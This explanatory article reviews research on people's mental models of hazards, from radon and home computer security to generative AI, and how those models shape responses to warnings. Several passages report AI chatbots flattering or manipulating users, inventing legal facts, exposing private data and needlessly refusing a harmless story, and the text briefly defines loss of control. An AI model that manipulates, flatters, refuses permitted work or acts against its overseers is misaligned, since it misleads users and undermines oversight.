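# How non-experts understand AI risk and act on warnings about it

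## What is a mental model of a risk, and why do warnings depend on it?

Research on how non-experts understand AI risk examines how they interpret warnings about artificial intelligence and what they do afterwards. Some warnings concern generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, images, sound or video on request. For example, a chatbot may give a wrong medical answer, or a criminal may copy someone's voice. Other warnings concern existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Studies of AI warnings are recent and draw on two older bodies of work. One is risk communication, the study of how to inform people about hazards so that they can decide well, which developed around subjects such as pesticides and nuclear power. The other is two decades of research on how ordinary people look after their home computers.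 Researchers in both fields came to think that people interpret a warning using their existing idea of how the hazard works.

Suppose a bank warns three customers that criminals can now use AI to copy a relative's voice, and may call in that voice to ask for money. One customer thinks of AI as film-studio equipment that works only on famous people, so he deletes the message. Another thinks a computer voice always sounds a little flat, so he plans to listen carefully, and a good copy will fool him. The third believes that an AI has been listening to her calls for months to learn her son's voice. She is wrong, since a short recording from social media would be enough, but she concludes that any voice on the phone could be fake. She decides that if her son calls in trouble, she will hang up and call him back on the number she already has.

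A person's mental model of a technology such as voice cloning is their working picture of how it functions, which they use to predict what will happen and choose what to do. When many non-experts share a mental model, researchers call it a folk model. A folk model can be wrong and still guide action, sometimes well.

The classic example is the household thermostat. Kempton (1986) interviewed people about how they heated their homes and found two theories. The feedback theory, which matches the engineering, holds that the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. The valve theory holds that the thermostat works like a tap, so a higher setting makes more heat flow. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory, and suggested that it may serve them very well from day to day. They turn the thermostat down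 at night to burn less fuel, which works. When they come home to a cold house they turn it far up, which does not make the furnace heat any faster. But walls and clothing may warm more slowly than air, as Kempton noted in another paper that year, so people can still feel cold when the air has reached its usual temperature. Turning the thermostat far up may therefore make them more comfortable, though not for the reason they expect.

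Wash and Rader (2011), in *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, made the same case for home computers. They argued that people can reach good security decisions from technically wrong models, so it may be more useful to reshape the models than to turn everyone into a junior expert. The paper sets out a research agenda, and this claim is closer to a starting assumption than to a measured result, though interviews give it some support. Wash had earlier described eight folk models of viruses and hackers among American home users, and Kauer, Günther and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, repeated the interviews with 26 people in Germany. They declined to mark models as correct or false, because most are partly both. Some of the Germans pictured hackers as professionals who go after company secrets and rich people. Such hackers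 exist, but the people who held this model thought they weren't worth a hacker's attention and made no effort to protect themselves. Their largely accurate belief left them worse off than the thermostat owners were with a false one.

### From hearing a warning to being safer

A warning reduces harm only if a whole chain of things goes right. For the cloned voice, the chain runs roughly like this:

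1. The customer notices the message among everything else the bank sends.
2. She understands what it describes.
3. She believes it.
4. She judges that it concerns her. (The man who thinks that only celebrities have their voices copied drops out here.)
5. She knows something to do, such as ringing back on a known number.
6. She thinks that ringing back would work, and that she could manage it.
7. She does it, with a frightened voice on the line.
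8. Ringing back does in fact expose the fraud.

The man who plans to listen for a robotic tone completes the first seven steps: he notices the warning, understands it, believes it, cares about it, chooses an action, trusts that action and carries it out. He still loses his money because the eighth step fails.

Step six contains two beliefs that psychologists distinguish. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a recommended action, and response efficacy is the belief that the action would work. A father may be sure that ringing back would unmask a thief but doubt that he could hang up on what sounds like his daughter crying. His neighbour would hang up on anyone, but assumes that the thieves would only try another way. The father needs practice, while the neighbour needs evidence that the action works. Theories of fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat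 in order to change behaviour, are based largely on these two beliefs. Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, summarised the research of the time as showing that a message changes behaviour best when it conveys both the threat and some means of controlling it.

Losses compound along the chain. If 80% of people got through each of the eight steps, and the steps were independent, about 17% of the audience would end up safer. If everybody noticed the warning and the other steps stayed the same, that would rise to 21%. Real steps are not independent, and nobody has measured all eight for a single AI warning, but compounding losses explain why a campaign can make a danger well known and still change little.

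Surveys on radon show the same pattern. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground and can cause lung cancer, and it kills at least 3,000 people a year in Canada. According to surveys cited in *Residents' perceptions of radon health risks*, 55% of Canadian households had heard of it and 6% of those had tested for it, or about 3% of all households. In the region around the capital, where levels are fairly high, 32% of people expressed some concern, 12% had tested and 3% had done anything to reduce the risk. A house that tests low needs no work, which helps explain the drop from testing to reducing the risk, but not the drop from concern to testing.

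Knowing more about a risk does not reliably lead people to act on it. In Slovenia, Perko and colleagues found only a weak link between what people knew about radon and whether they intended to test or repair their homes. Intentions were more strongly linked to how bad people thought the consequences were, how exposed they felt, and whether family and friends were dealing with radon. *Contributions of the radonorm project to European and international radiation protection research* also describes a Slovenian result in which people rated radon as riskier when it was labelled an "indoor air pollutant" than when it was labelled a "naturally occurring gas", yet the "natural" label produced stronger intentions to test. This result concerns intentions, not actual testing, but it is a reason to be cautious about judging a warning by how worried its readers become.

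### The mental models approach

If people interpret a warning through the mental model they already have of a risk, the writer of the warning needs to find out what that model is. In the early 1990s, M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a procedure for this at Carnegie Mellon University. Their main rule, given in *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of their 2002 book, is that a message should focus on what people need to know but don't yet know.

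The researchers first gather what specialists know about the hazard and draw it as an influence diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. In a diagram for Covid-19, an arrow would run from age to severe illness. The diagram leaves out facts that don't bear on a choice the audience faces. Bostrom points out, for example, that knowing lead is one of radon's decay products doesn't help a homeowner get radon out of the house.

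Researchers then hold long interviews with members of the audience, starting with questions that are as open as possible. The radon interviews opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." The interviewer asked about particular topics only afterwards: where radon comes from, what it does, how to measure and reduce it, and whether the person's own home was at risk. A questionnaire would have supplied the researchers' own categories, and people would have ticked ideas they hadn't thought of before.

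The researchers then compare what people said with the diagram and look for gaps that would change a decision. Sometimes the gap is in the experts' knowledge. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) describes a project in Kenya to understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses. The experts had been thinking about germs and did not know that shoppers avoided dipped birds for fear of the chemical. Because interviews take so much time, the researchers follow them with a survey to find out how common each belief is in a larger group.

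Last, the researchers write the message and test it, often by asking readers to think aloud as they read. Roth and colleagues showed in 1990 why testing matters. Three leading specialists had written a handbook for managers of chemical plants with 14 sample risk comparisons, each labelled by how acceptable they expected the public to find it. Roth's team asked four groups to judge the samples and found no correlation between their judgements and the specialists' labels.

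### What the radon study found

Radon was a good hazard to start with because experts and the public disagreed sharply about it. In 1987 experts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls, the public ranked radon at or near the bottom of a list of 25.

Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan interviewed people in the way described above, gave them photographs to sort, and coded each statement into either the influence diagram or a list of ideas that no expert held. Of those interviewed, 63% mentioned that radon causes cancer, but only 21% named lung cancer, while 29% named breast cancer. Fifty-eight percent thought that radon affects plants, and 21% thought that it comes from garbage. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 24 people, in which one answer would shift a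 figure by about four points, so the order of the beliefs is more informative than the exact percentages.

Not every error in that list matters. Someone who thinks radon harms houseplants may test for it sooner. The belief that radon contaminates a house permanently was more harmful. In more than 30% of those interviewed, failure to mention that radon decays appeared to go together with beliefs about contamination. Half of any quantity of radon decays in under four days, and a fan and a pipe that carry the gas from the soil outdoors largely solve the problem. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recall that people imagined something like a toxic waste site. Anyone who pictures her home that way has little reason to buy a test, because all she could learn from it is that the house is ruined. Half of the people interviewed named no way of reducing radon, even when asked directly, and a fifth named none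 in the photograph session either. So the gap that most needed filling was at step five of the chain, since people had heard of a danger but knew no remedy.

The team turned these beliefs into a true-or-false test that also allowed answers such as "maybe" and "don't know". Its statements mixed expert knowledge with misconceptions from the interviews, such as the belief that some of the radon people breathe comes from rotting garbage. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) then compared three brochures about radon by assigning them to undergraduates at random. The students took the 58-statement test and answered multiple-choice, recall and problem-solving questions. Those who read the brochures written with the new method knew more afterward than the comparison groups.

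But they were students, not homeowners, and nobody checked whether any houses were tested. Much of the later work has the same weakness. The scoping review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, whose searches date from 2014, found more than 100 papers that used the approach, but only 12 that wrote a message and evaluated it. All 12 reported a benefit on at least one measure. Eleven measured knowledge, five assigned people at random, and in most cases the same researchers wrote both the message and the questions, which favors their own message.

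One of the 12 did track behaviour. Downs and colleagues showed adolescent girls in American cities a video about sexually transmitted disease, or gave them a book or brochure on the subject. The girls who saw the video did not score significantly higher on knowledge. Six months later, however, clinical tests found disease about twice as often in the comparison group. This is a single trial, but it measured health outcomes, and a researcher who had looked only at knowledge scores would have concluded that the video did not work.

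### Who can reduce an AI risk

Radon is in one respect an easy case because a household that learns the facts can fix the problem itself. Bostrom separated these decisions, about one's own and one's family's exposure, from decisions people make through democratic government, where each person has little control but can add to the debate. AI warnings cover both kinds of decision and many in between, and they fall into three groups according to who can reduce the harm.

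Users can prevent some harms mostly by themselves. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about a drug dose can check the label or ask a pharmacist before acting on it. Developers can make wrong answers rarer, but the user can take every step needed to avoid the harm without their help, as a homeowner can with radon.

Preventing voice-cloning fraud takes action by both the customer and other people. Calling the relative back exposes a cloned voice if the relative picks up. A plan the family has agreed on beforehand helps, and a bank that holds unusual payments for a day helps a great deal. A warning aimed only at the customer puts the whole burden on the person with the least time to think.

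Other harms can be prevented mainly by firms and governments. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop them. Another is mass-casualty misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon. No private precaution protects a household against either. People can still take protective actions such as voting, writing to a representative or joining a campaign. For these actions, the two kinds of efficacy can differ, because almost anyone can write a letter but may doubt that it will matter.

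A wrong mental model of a risk can lead the public to support the wrong remedy. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), gives the example of people who believed that getting rid of spray cans would substantially reduce global warming. She also warns that a message that makes a risk seem more severe without explaining how to control it can produce only worry.

Success is also harder to measure in this group. When Maharik and Fischhoff tested a brochure on nuclear power sources in spacecraft, they recorded knowledge and attitudes, since readers could do nothing themselves to reduce the risk. Researchers who test warnings about loss of control can likewise record what people believe afterwards, and perhaps whether they sign a petition or vote, but whether the warnings made the harm less likely depends on what firms and governments do next.

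## How do home computer users picture threats, and which advice do they follow?

Home computer security falls between radon and loss of control over AI. Owners can install most of the protection themselves, as homeowners can install a radon fan, but much of the harm from an unprotected computer is done to strangers. It is also the field where researchers have looked most closely at how beliefs about a threat make some advice seem sensible and other advice silly.

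Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, asked why so many home users ignore expert advice that takes little effort to follow. He interviewed 33 people in three cities in the American Midwest, 23 of them in the summer of 2007 and 10 a year later, for about 45 minutes each. He started with people he knew, asked them to recommend others, and excluded anyone with training in computers. He then chose the most varied group he could find from the rest, ranging from a 19-year-old student to retirees over 70.

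He spent much of each interview on times when people had run into a security problem or tried to prevent one, because he reasoned that people really hold the beliefs they have acted on. By the second round he had some tentative models, so he looked for people who would contradict them. He also asked these later interviewees to react to scenarios in which a virus was on their computer, a hacker had broken in, or a thief had stolen their identity.

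### Eight folk models and the advice they let through

Most of the people Wash interviewed used "virus" for any harmful program, and they understood such programs in four ways. Some knew only that viruses are bad and could not say what one would do to them. Some thought a virus was an especially bad piece of buggy software that crashes a computer once the owner runs it. Others thought that pranksters write viruses to annoy people, and that you can catch one by visiting a shady website. The rest thought that criminals write viruses to steal personal and financial information, and that these viruses can spread by themselves and may give no sign that they are there.

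Their ideas about hackers also fell into four types. Some people imagined digital graffiti artists who are young, clever and badly behaved, show off to their friends and choose victims more or less at random. Some imagined burglars who look for bank details on any computer that is easy to break into. In what Wash called the "big fish" model, hackers are professional criminals who target the rich and important. In the "contractor" model, they are young technical people who work for organised criminals and break into large databases, where they can take thousands of records at once.

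Wash then worked out whether each of twelve common pieces of expert advice would look important, possibly useful or unnecessary to someone who held each model. The table shows the cases that differ most clearly.

| Advice | Who took it seriously | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leave attachments from strangers unopened | Everyone | Nobody |
| Choose downloads with care | Everyone | Nobody |
| Run antivirus software and scan regularly | People who thought viruses help criminals steal; people who saw hackers as burglars who might leave a virus behind | People who took viruses for buggy software; people who knew only that viruses are bad |
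| Keep away from untrustworthy websites | People who thought viruses are pranks or tools of crime | People who took viruses for buggy software, since looking at a page installs nothing |
| Turn off scripts, the small programs that web pages run | Nobody | Everyone, because no one knew what scripts were |
| Defend the computer against hackers | People who imagined graffiti artists or burglars, with varying effort | People who believed in big fish or contractors |

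Users' beliefs about threats mostly explain why they rejected some advice. Someone who thinks a virus is a program you have to run can conclude that avoiding strange programs is enough to stay safe, and that a virus scanner is a waste of money. The advice about attachments made sense under every model of the threat, and everyone accepted it.

A retired bus driver on a modest pension might hold the big fish model. His internet provider sends him a leaflet that tells him to choose a long password, switch on the firewall (a filter that blocks unwanted connections) and install updates promptly, because hackers are looking for computers like his. He believes that hackers exist and are good at their work, but he can't think of anything they would want from him, so he sees no benefit in following the advice. He has noticed the warning, understood it and believed most of it, but, like the man who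 thought that criminals only copy the voices of celebrities, he doesn't think it concerns him.

Telling the bus driver more about how skilled hackers are could make things worse, because the more skilled they seem to him, the less he expects them to bother with a pensioner. He will take news of a break-in at a bank as confirmation. He doesn't know that attackers use programs that try huge numbers of computers automatically, so trying his takes almost no extra effort. He also doesn't know that his computer is useful to them even if his bank account is empty. He might still run a virus scan every night, because he has a separate idea of where viruses come from. He might have agreed to install updates if a leaflet had presented them as protection against viruses.

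Experts can dismiss warnings for the same reason. *Mining the Mind* (Thompson and McGill, 2017) describes the 1994 Moura mine disaster in Queensland, when a gas explosion killed 11 miners. There had been signs for six weeks that the coal was heating, but people at the mine believed that coal takes six months to reach a dangerous temperature, and they played down or overlooked the signs.

### Why botnets were hard to see

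Wash used these models to explain why botnets are so hard to eliminate. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely, for example to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The attacker mainly wants each computer's internet connection. The hijacking program usually leaves the owner's files alone and uses little of the computer's capacity, and it often spreads without the owner running anything.

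Hardly any of the folk models would lead a person to expect a botnet infection. Someone who thinks of viruses as buggy software expects crashes, but there are none. Someone who thinks of them as pranks expects something annoying on the screen. People who believe that viruses are used for crime come closest, but they watch for stolen money or a stolen identity, and the botnet's operator may take neither. People who picture hackers as burglars also look for theft, and nothing goes missing. The big fish and contractor models are the most harmful here, because people who hold them believe that an ordinary home computer is of no interest, when a botnet's operator wants as many as possible.

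Most American internet users were still unfamiliar with the word "botnet" years later. In a June 2016 quiz of 1,055 of them, 16% knew that a botnet is a group of networked computers that hackers use to steal data, and the median respondent answered five of the 13 questions correctly (Pew Research Center, 2017). People can understand the danger without knowing the term, so 16% is probably a low estimate of how many had some idea of it.

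Better knowledge would solve only part of the problem. A computer owner who fully understood botnets would also know that the spam and flooded websites harm other people, an effect called an externality. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people may be right to refuse advice that mostly benefits others. Warnings about botnets therefore have to appeal to something besides self-interest, or the work has to be left to someone better placed to do it, such as the internet provider.

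### What larger surveys found

Thirty-three interviews can show that a way of thinking exists and how it works, but not how common it is or whether people who think that way behave differently. Two surveys examined those questions.

Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, surveyed 1,993 American internet users, chosen to be representative. They measured how strongly each person held five beliefs: that viruses create visible problems, that you can protect yourself against them, that you catch them on the internet, that hackers target home users, and that hackers target others. They did not ask people to pick one of the eight models. They also asked what people regularly did to protect their computers.

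Many people held these beliefs only weakly, and they were the least likely to say that they took protective action. They resemble the interviewees who knew only that viruses are bad. Yet people with more education, who tended to hold more sophisticated beliefs about security, also tended to report fewer precautions. Wash and Rader concluded that some kinds of knowledge help more than others, and that different people should receive different messages.

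The reason more educated people took fewer precautions is less clear. They may have learned which precautions they could skip, or felt confident that they could spot trouble without help. Their beliefs may also not be the cause, since people with more education also have different jobs, equipment and amounts of free time.

Thompson and McGill studied how common Wash's eight models are. A recruitment firm supplied 609 usable responses from American adults, who ranked possible answers to questions about who creates viruses, what viruses do, who hackers are and whom they attack. Sixty-nine percent ranked theft of information first among the effects of a virus, and 82% thought that hackers mainly look for information. When asked whom hackers target, 54% said anyone and 35% said hackers go where there is an opportunity. The remaining 11% or so chose one of the two answers that begin "not me",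 which say that hackers target rich and important people or large databases.

The most damaging belief in the interviews looks like a minority view, but the rankings may understate how common it is, because ranking answers from a list is easier than explaining a threat unprompted. Someone who has never thought about why a hacker would choose one computer over another can still recognise "anyone" as the sensible answer.

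The survey also raises doubt about whether the beliefs in each of the eight models go together. If they did, someone who thinks that pranksters write viruses should also think that viruses are for causing mischief. Thompson and McGill looked for such links with a technique that shops use to find products that customers buy together, but found only the most popular answers. When they used software to sort people into groups, it produced two groups for viruses and two for hackers.

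In the sample, 76% saw viruses as a way to steal information, although half of this group thought mischievous hackers create them. The other 24% expected viruses to disrupt things and make the computer run badly. The sample split almost evenly between people who thought hackers work alone and people who thought they work for organised crime. Most people seem to hold a mixture of beliefs, and the eight models may describe the people who spoke most clearly better than they describe everyone else.

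### How strongly beliefs predicted behaviour

Thompson and McGill compared beliefs with behaviour for 299 people, whom they had asked about five recommended security habits on phones and tablets. People who thought that hackers work for organised crime reported an average of 2.41 habits, versus 2.01 for those who thought that hackers work alone. A randomly chosen person from the first group would report more habits than one from the second about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

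For viruses, the gap was smaller (2.26 habits versus 1.97) and could not be distinguished from chance. Only 63 people expected mere disruption, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

Even the result for hackers is shaky. Thompson and McGill compared habits, perceived severity and perceived vulnerability for each pair of groups, making six such comparisons in all. Three were statistically significant by the usual test, but none would have been under the strictest common correction for making six comparisons. They reasonably described the analysis as exploratory.

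The study also did not directly test the bus driver's reasoning. It left beliefs about whom hackers target out of the grouping because those beliefs did little to distinguish participants, and it did not compare the 11% or so who answered "not me" with everyone else. That smaller group would have had only around 30 of the 299 participants.

Every group rated the severity of the threat between 5.5 and 6 on a scale from one to seven, yet every group reported fewer than half of the five habits. Nearly everyone in the survey already thought the threat was serious, so a campaign that only made it sound more serious would have had little room to increase their concern.

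The studies provide mixed evidence on whether correct knowledge makes people safer. People who thought that organised criminals were behind hacking were closer to the truth and reported slightly more precautions. But the contractor model is also fairly accurate, since organised criminals do steal large databases, and in the interviews it led people to do nothing about hackers. A true belief seems to help when it leads people to think that the threat affects them and that a precaution would stop it.

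All of this evidence rests on what people say they do. Wash, Emilee Rader and Chris Fennell checked such answers in *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) by recording what 122 people did on their computers for six weeks and also surveying them. The answers matched the records for only a few behaviours, mostly those that require the user to do something specific regularly. Thompson and McGill also counted "unsure" as "no", so a phone owner who had never noticed that updates install themselves would have lost a point. Such errors can hide a real link between belief and behaviour, or create a false one if people who fear hackers feel they ought to claim more precautions.

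The direction of causation is also uncertain. People may install antivirus software because they believe it works, but they may also believe it works because a computer shop installed it and nothing has gone wrong since. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing the beliefs of randomly chosen people and recording what they do.

The interviews with 26 Germans produced results broadly in line with Wash's, but nobody seems to have repeated the interviews or the surveys on a large scale since 2020. Wash has since worked mostly on how people recognise fraudulent emails, and in October 2026 he and three colleagues published a study of how people respond to attempted bank fraud online. The figures on how many people hold each belief are therefore about a decade old and come from the United States.

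All eight models concern strangers, and later interviews suggest that they were incomplete from the start. *Should I Worry? (2018)* reports interviews with 67 people in five countries who had recently had a suspicious login on their Facebook accounts, and adds four folk models in which the victim knows the attacker. A person who suspects a former partner has different reasons to act from one who suspects a criminal gang, and may need different advice. Interviewees in India also talked more about government actors.

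People also turn advice down for reasons other than their folk models. *How I Learned to be Secure* (Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek, 2016) surveyed 526 people chosen to match the American census, and found that many accepted advice because they trusted its source, without judging the content. Others rejected advice because it was inconvenient or read too much like marketing. Even if the bus driver had believed that hackers wanted his computer, he might have thrown the leaflet away because it came from a company that also sells security software.

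## How do non-experts picture AI and the ways it fails?

The people Wash interviewed wanted to keep viruses and hackers out, whereas people choose to use chatbots and mostly like them. A person's mental model of AI therefore affects which answers she checks and whom she blames when something goes wrong, as well as what she fears.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works. They discarded answers that appeared to be written by ChatGPT and sorted the remaining 11,800 or so into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand. The most common metaphors were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and a brain, at 10% each. Search engines followed at 9%, then assistants and robots at 8% each. Fifty-seven people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

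The researchers asked how much people trusted AI and whether they wanted to use it, but not what they feared. So we partly have to infer what each picture leads people to fear and overlook, much as Wash had to work out which advice would make sense to someone who thought viruses were pranks.

### Six pictures of AI

People who think of a chatbot as a search engine or a library assume that every answer already exists somewhere. One participant described AI as Google pretending to be a human and giving the top answers instead of links. People with this picture will worry about old or one-sided sources, but they won't expect an answer that has no source at all. If they ask for a court ruling about garden fences and get a case name, a year and a page number, they will take the detail as proof that the ruling exists. But a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes by repeatedly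 picking a likely next word, so it can produce a plausible ruling that no court ever made. The search engine picture is still partly right, because many chatbots now also search the web and report what they find.

People who compare AI to a calculator often mean that the result depends on what you put in. If an answer is wrong, they tend to assume that they asked badly. If they asked carefully, they will trust the answer as they would trust a calculator's. They won't think to ask twice, since a calculator gives the same answer every time. But a chatbot usually chooses among likely words partly at random, so a second attempt may contradict the first and give the user a reason to doubt both.

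The third picture is of a person or a mind. The groups for brain, assistant, child, teacher and friend make up about 27% of the answers. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common over the period, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. Cheng and colleagues also used software to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it". By that measure, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%.

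People judge one another partly by manner, and users who judge a chatbot the same way may miss faults that look like good manners. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one neutral and one manipulative. Participants readily noticed false claims of authority, commercial motives and prying questions, but often missed or excused flattery, politeness and long-windedness, especially when concentrating on a task. Picturing a chatbot as a person can also help users, though. One participant in the metaphor study compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time, has a lot to say and doesn't understand the context, a picture that would lead a user to check a chatbot's medical advice.

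Few of the metaphors mention the company behind the chatbot. To find out where people think their information goes, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people to book a hotel through Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, stopping just before the final step, and then to draw the path their details took. Their drawings for Gemini varied:

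- Nine showed the chatbot passing the details straight to the booking service, with no sign of Google.
- Four treated Gemini and Google as one and the same.
- Four thought that Gemini simply handed everything to Google, which did the work.
- Four saw Gemini as the main actor and judged it separately from Google. One of them assumed that Google had stricter rules for handling data.

All 21 participants left OpenAI out of their drawings of ChatGPT. They also trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini, which surprised the researchers, since people usually trust a service more when one company runs all of it. Participants may have worried less about ChatGPT because they didn't picture a company behind it that they might distrust. They may also have been reassured by the familiar name of Expedia, which ChatGPT used to search for hotels.

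Users who think about the company behind an AI will worry about advertising and the reuse of their data. One participant quoted the saying, "If you're not paying, you're the product." These users may pay less attention to mistakes that nobody intended. Thinking about the company can also make people less careful, as with one woman who was fairly relaxed about giving Gemini her card details because she already knew Google.

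The few people who called AI a thief were thinking of the writing and pictures companies copied to train it and the jobs it might take. They trusted AI less and were less willing to use it, even after accounting for age, sex, race and experience with AI. They probably overlook the harm AI can do to people who never use it. A man who refuses to use chatbots may feel that he has dealt with the problem, but criminals can still phone him using an AI copy of his daughter's voice.

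The last picture is the film villain. Some of the people who called AI a robot mentioned the Terminator. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to be a hostile machine with a body will see little danger in a polite program that helps with homework. She may dismiss a warning about loss of control as science fiction, like the bus driver who believed hackers were real but thought they had no interest in him. She may also overlook people who use AI to do harm, because she expects the machine itself to be the villain.

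These pictures explain only some of the differences in trust. Age, sex, race, date and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, along with scores for how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, raised that to 21%. Each person gave only one metaphor, though most people probably hold several models at once, as Thompson and McGill found for viruses. People may also choose a friendly metaphor because they already trust AI. Experiments suggest that messages can change beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people were randomly assigned to watch short videos. Those who saw chatbots presented as companions credited them with more mental abilities. A video presenting them as machines made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

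### Which failures people expect

Metaphors give only a rough idea of what people expect to go wrong. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked people directly. In the summer of 2025, they surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that opinions of ChatGPT would not influence the answers. Each participant read one of 24 situations, many taken from reported incidents, which together covered 12 kinds of failure.

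About half of the participants read only the situation, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend has an allergy, and wrote down something that could go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong, in this case a recipe containing a cereal with nuts, and wrote down a possible consequence. Each of the 24 situations had two versions, and about 20 people read each version.

Eight people with training in responsible AI (five doctoral students, two master's students and an assistant professor) checked the situations. Four of them judged each situation, first on their own and then after reading the researchers' explanation of the failure. At least three of the four agreed with the explanation in 21 cases, and the researchers relabeled two of the other three cases. This check shows that the labels are reasonable, but not how experts would have answered the survey themselves.

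Among people who read only the situation, 27.8% of answers described poor output, such as rambling or robotic text, and 26.7% described invented facts (hallucination). These were also the most common faults when participants explained their general opinion of what AI can do, where 10.5% mentioned poor output and 15.3% mentioned invented facts. In that earlier question, 54.8% of answers were entirely positive. One person called AI "non biased and fact based".

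Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect and use data, although both are common in reported incidents. They also seldom thought of developers being vague about what a system can do, or of uses that developers didn't foresee. Li and colleagues call some of these failures upstream because they begin when a company designs, trains or releases a system.

The next table lists one situation for each kind of failure, with the consequence people named most often after reading what went wrong. The counts are out of roughly 20.

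| Kind of failure | What happened | Most common consequence named |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Waso cites a nonexistent law in a dispute over a fence | Legal trouble, 17 |
| Lack of common sense | It suggests a recipe with nuts for a friend with an allergy | Injury, 17 |
| Faulty safety limits | It refuses to write a story with child characters | Wasted time, 8 |
| Output that ignores the context | It replies with gibberish when asked to summarise an article | Wasted time, 12 |
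| Problematic data collection or use | It gives out a real person's name, email address and phone number | Exposure of private information, 10 |
| Poor training data | It writes racist stereotypes into a story's characters | Stereotyping, 6 |
| Unclear limits | A "robot veterinarian" recommends putting down a dog with diarrhoea | Loss of life, 12 |
| Unwelcome use | Students use it for essays that should be their own work | Trouble at school, 10 |
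| Malicious use | A newspaper writer uses it to invent a fatal train accident | False beliefs, 12 |
| Careless professional use | A lawyer copies its text into court filings unchecked | Legal trouble, 9 |
| Unanticipated use | A teacher asks it whether students' essays are AI-written | Trouble at school, 17 |
| Disputed use | A celebrity says that compromising pictures are fakes | Damage to reputation, 12 |

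People seldom expected the harm from an upstream failure, but they could see it once they had read about the result. In one situation, the user asked Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby. Among people who read only that much, eight expected wasted time and four expected an injury, and privacy was not among the common answers. When others read that Waso had returned a stranger's contact details, ten named the exposure of private information. In another situation, the user asked for ideas for a long weekend, and 18 people expected nothing worse than wasted time. In the version with the failure, Waso correctly remarked that the user hadn't travelled for months, though the user hadn't mentioned this recently.

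The survey itself probably made this gap look wider. Someone asked what might go wrong with a trivia quiz is unlikely to mention copyright, even if she reads about it every week. Most of the situations also cast the respondent as the user, and Li and colleagues note that this may have discouraged people from imagining a malicious user. The sample was also unusually experienced with AI. Ninety-three percent had used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. The 63 people who used no such tools mentioned problems with data collection more often than the users did, and one of them called the technology a product of theft.

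Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they experience. A user can see an invented fact, but not the training data. Flattery is also visible, but participants in the flattery study often let it pass, so people seem to notice a fault most easily when it gets in their way.

The participants most often thought of mistakes in the AI's output, but rated misuse by people as more likely. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays called it very likely, perhaps because such stories are common in the news. Participants rated physical harm as less likely than other kinds of harm, which matches the record of reported incidents.

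The harm people imagined depended more on the situation than on the type of failure. Waso's claim that no African country begins with K and its recipe with nuts are both failures of common sense, but the claim made people think of false beliefs and the recipe made them think of injury. This may be why a label saying that AI can make mistakes gives people so little to act on, since they have to work out for themselves which mistakes would matter.

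### Whom people hold responsible

Li and colleagues asked survey participants who should address the harms of generative AI, allowing more than one answer. Participants most often named governments and regulators (48.9%) and AI companies (46.7%). Only 11.6% named users and 7.1% the general public, while 29.5% said that several parties should share the work. Participants wanted users to check facts and avoid relying on AI too much, but some said that schools or companies would first need to teach people how. In the flattery study, some participants blamed the chatbot itself, which makes sense if they saw it as a kind of person.

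Experts largely agree with the public on this question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists run in late 2025. The specialists gave anonymous ratings over several rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's reasons. For most of the 24 risks, they rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers and of governance bodies such as regulators at 4 or 5 out of 5. For members of the public who are only affected by AI, they rated responsibility at 2 or 3 for most risks, but vulnerability at 4 or 5.

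### Where the public and experts differ

The two groups differ more over which risks worry them. When Li's participants explained their opinion of AI's impact, 12.8% mentioned lost jobs, 11.6% environmental damage and 10.4% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the concentration of power and 22.1% disinformation. Another 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, and the same share chose the loss of a shared sense of reality.

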